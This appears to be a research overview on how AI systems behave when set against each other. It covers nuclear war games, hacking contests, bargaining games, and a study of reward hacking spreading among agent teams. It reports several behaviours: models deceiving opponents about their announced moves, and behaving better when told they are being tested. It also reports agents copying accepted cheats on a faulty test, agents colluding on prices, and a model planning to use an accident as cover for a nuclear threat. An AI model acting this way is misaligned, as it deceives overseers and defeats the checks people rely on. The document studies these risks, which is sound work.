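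States with weak governments are more prone to civil war, and Goldstein warns that AIs could win such a war and turn the country into a state of their own. As one remedy, he considers letting stronger states intervene more freely in weaker ones. That might stop an AI from taking over, but a powerful country could also use the threat of AI as an excuse to invade.

Even a peaceful settlement could harm another region. Fearon notes that princes often bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and it did not regain independence until 1918. Two AI powers that wanted to avoid a war over cobalt could likewise agree to share the mines of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and its government might be too weak to refuse.

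## What happens when AI systems are set against each other in tests

Researchers have put language models into simulated nuclear crises, hacking contests, bargaining games and teams of programmers, but nobody can yet test two transformative AI systems against each other. The existing tests show which conditions make today's models more aggressive, more cooperative or more likely to cheat. They are weaker evidence about systems with real weapons, long-term aims and much greater abilities.

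### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the language models they put in charge of invented countries escalated conflicts, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two rival nuclear powers. Each played six games against each of the other models and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all.

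On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind designed for the battlefield. The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2.

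| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models because they learned that it would hold back. It escalated far more when the scenario set a final turn. In one game, it mostly held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the stakes may explain part of the change. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a similar pattern in hundreds of simulated runs, where nuclear first use tended to occur when one side was about to lose on the battlefield.

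The models also misled each other. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level moves, which built trust, but at higher levels it went beyond its announcement 60–70% of the time. Payne invited some deception by asking for an announcement and an action separately, but did not tell Claude when to be honest.

In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when losing badly. Opponents became less aggressive after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

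### Objections to the war games

The rules of Payne's games rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so a concession brought a player closer to defeat. Payne also told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and willing to take high risks.

Random accidents also contributed to escalation, because they could only make an action more aggressive. The LessWrong critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 accidents across the 21 games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars occurred when an accident escalated a less extreme action chosen by GPT-5.2. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

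Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models learned to escalate from human writing. Books on nuclear strategy contain much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat. Panda and Reddie also object that games between AI models reveal little about how human leaders would behave. This objection is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict a war between people, but it matters less for predicting what AI systems would do.

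In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a different result when they let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely. Playing two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, the AIs avoided war even after one side received new tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Each version had only a few runs, so the result is tentative. It is also not very reassuring, since a government that used AI to fight a war would presumably give it an objective.

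*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. The models were giving one-off advice and had no opponent.

Even a low rate of nuclear use per move can add up over a long crisis. According to the LessWrong critique, the most aggressive model in Payne's games used tactical nuclear weapons or something worse in at most 11% of its moves. A model that did so in only 2% of its moves would still use a nuclear weapon at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, assuming each move were independent.

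The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time to only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Language may also affect the answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models the same nine rounds of escalating history and varied only the language, and some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

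Models may also behave better when they are told they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. The chance of victory had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the added sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it.

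These experiments show that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of restraint in another. They give little basis for predicting whether a far more capable system would escalate. Such a system might assess its opponent more accurately and avoid some wars, or it might escalate because it finds a way to win.

### Hacking contests

Contests in software security have clearer results, because a fix either works or does not. The largest was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK* how seven finalists competed in 2025 with systems that ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers hid 63 flaws in real open-source programs, most of them modelled on past flaws.

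By DARPA's count, the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. These figures combine the work of seven teams, so a single defender would have done worse. Nobody attacked the programs during the contest, so it did not test whether the fixes would have arrived in time. An earlier DARPA contest, which ended in 2016, included attacks as well as fixes, but *ATLANTIS* (2025) notes that it used simplified programs built for the purpose.

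The finalists published their systems, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found all seven largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on contest infrastructure that no longer existed. Chin and colleagues adapted the winning system, which then found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects. A small country's security team might not have the engineers to adapt such a system.

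Contests in which AI agents attack and defend at the same time have produced conflicting results. In the 23 contests mentioned earlier, from *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), defenders did better unless they had to meet a strict standard. Both sides used Claude Sonnet 4, so neither had a better model, and the defenders detected 60.9% of the flaws. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), by contrast, models succeeded in only 20–40% of such challenges and did worse at defending than at attacking.

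Different machines and scoring rules may explain the disagreement. Both tests used models from 2025, which were much weaker than those of 2026, so the success rates are a poor guide to a contest between transformative systems. The tests also leave out the advantage of having a better model than the opponent, which would matter most in such a contest.

### Bargaining and shared resources

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds collusion to the dangers of miscoordination and conflict. AI systems collude when they cooperate in situations where people need them to compete or check each other.

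*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a simple game to test what makes conflict more likely. In each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. A player does best by attacking alone, second best if nobody attacks, third best if everyone attacks, and worst by doing nothing and being attacked. Four models each played 20 games of every version against copies of themselves.

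| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players who do not know how long the game will last | 65% |
| Two players who can also send each other messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know that the game lasts ten rounds | 100% |

Exchanging messages helped the players cooperate, even though nothing made them keep their promises. Cooperation suffered most when they knew which round would be the last. An attacker in the tenth and final round has no future cooperation to lose, so each player expects an attack then. That gives each a reason to attack in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. A real AI might reason the same way if it knew when its developer would replace it.

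The three-player result is weaker evidence than it seems against the hope that a larger number of AIs would be safer, because adding players would produce more attacks even if none of them became more aggressive. If each player had an independent 41% chance of attacking at some point, about 65% of two-player games and 79% of three-player games would end in an attack. These figures are close to what Chupilkin observed, although copies of one model probably do not act independently. The game also gives players no way to defend themselves or join forces against an attacker, and those are the main reasons to expect safety in numbers.

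Models rarely completed deals in a more complicated game. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 models fight 54 matches on a small map where they could see only part of what their opponent was doing. They could exchange messages and offer ceasefires, peace or a chance to surrender. They sent many messages, but only one match ended in peace, and about 85% ended in a nuclear victory. This was largely because a win was worth three points and peace only one to each side, and the instructions presented peace merely as a way to force a draw.

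Older experiments tested whether AI agents would overuse shared resources or collude. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues had groups of agents share resources such as a fishery that would collapse if they took too much. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had AI agents set prices for competing firms. The agents soon charged more than competitive prices, partly to avoid a price war, though they weren't told to collude.

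So models can fail to cooperate when people would want them to, and can also cooperate in ways people would not want. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting agents read each other's code or bind themselves to a promise. None of these experiments allowed either, so they are evidence only about AIs that have no better way to build trust than talking.

### How cheating spreads between AI agents

People who hope many AIs would be safer than one often assume that the systems would check each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something close to this assumption in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code that merely produced the answer the test expected, and to report the problem if they could not complete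 the task honestly.

Agents often worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automated system marked code as accepted if it passed the tests, including the faulty test. The table gives results from several experiments with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
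| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

One reason is that the system's acceptance looked like permission. Agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they saw no cheat but read that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. The cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which may be why some copied it even after a rejection.

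Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds without warnings, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

This matters for any safety plan that multiplies the chances of separate failures. If three agents each had a 7% chance of cheating, independently of the others, all three would cheat only about 0.03% of the time. But if the system accepted the first agent's cheat and each of the others then had a 94% chance of copying it, all three would cheat about 6% of the time, or 180 times as often. In the earlier example of 100 AIs, some could likewise behave well at first and change after seeing what others got away with.

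Some of the study's results are encouraging. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so an agent whose only job is to check may be much more reliable than one trying to finish the same task. Using different models could also help, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats, so no developer's models are a dependable safeguard.

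The cheating also carried over little to new agents or new problems. When a new agent took over with only written notes from one that had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated 39% of the time, compared with 32% without that history. In the large networks, none of the agents cheated on a second problem. Cheating to pass a faulty programming test is far less serious than joining an attack on people, and agents that do the first might refuse the second. The experiments show that bad behaviour can spread between AIs without changing their goals or training, but not how far this would extend to more harmful acts.

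### Automated weapons and the speed of escalation

Automated weapons are already used against each other in war. In Ukraine, both armies use attack drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target, so they still work when jamming cuts the operator's radio link. Ukraine also sends interceptor drones against Russian attack drones, and some of the interceptors home in automatically. A person usually still selects the target or launches the weapon. There is no confirmed public case of two AI systems escalating a war by reacting to each other.

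Operators can have very little time to correct a machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British jet and a US Navy jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three people. A similar error against an enemy's aircraft during a standoff could start a war, especially if the enemy's defences also responded automatically.

Payne cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's warning that algorithms could act faster than people can deliberate. If two automated systems each took five seconds to answer the other's move, they could complete ten rounds in 100 seconds. An official who needed ten minutes to understand the first report would be too late to influence any of those rounds.

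Financial markets have already had an episode like this. On 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by 5–6% within minutes, partly because automated traders were reacting to one another, and recovered almost as quickly. A five-second halt in trading on one exchange helped to stop the fall. Rival armies have no shared authority that can halt both of them at once, and each may fear that pausing first would give the other an advantage. They also cannot undo a missile strike the way a market can recover its losses.

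Accidents would be hard to explain at that speed. In Payne's games, a model was told when its own escalation was accidental, but its opponent saw only the action. Some models then planned to exploit the mistake. One version of Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. An opponent might therefore have good reason to doubt a government that tried to explain a real accident.

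Governments have set some limits on AI's role in nuclear decisions. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions, and recommends extending the agreement to every nuclear-armed state. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use. These statements do not cover drones, conventional missiles or cyberattacks, any of which could start a crisis that became nuclear. They also allow AI to shape the advice leaders receive, and a leader with ten minutes to decide may have little else to rely on.

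Some governments might even want to reduce human control over nuclear weapons. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people may find a nuclear threat more believable when an automated system stands behind it, because nobody can lose their nerve and call off the launch. A weak state that feared a sudden attack could find this attractive, even though its leaders could not then stop a launch triggered by a false alarm.
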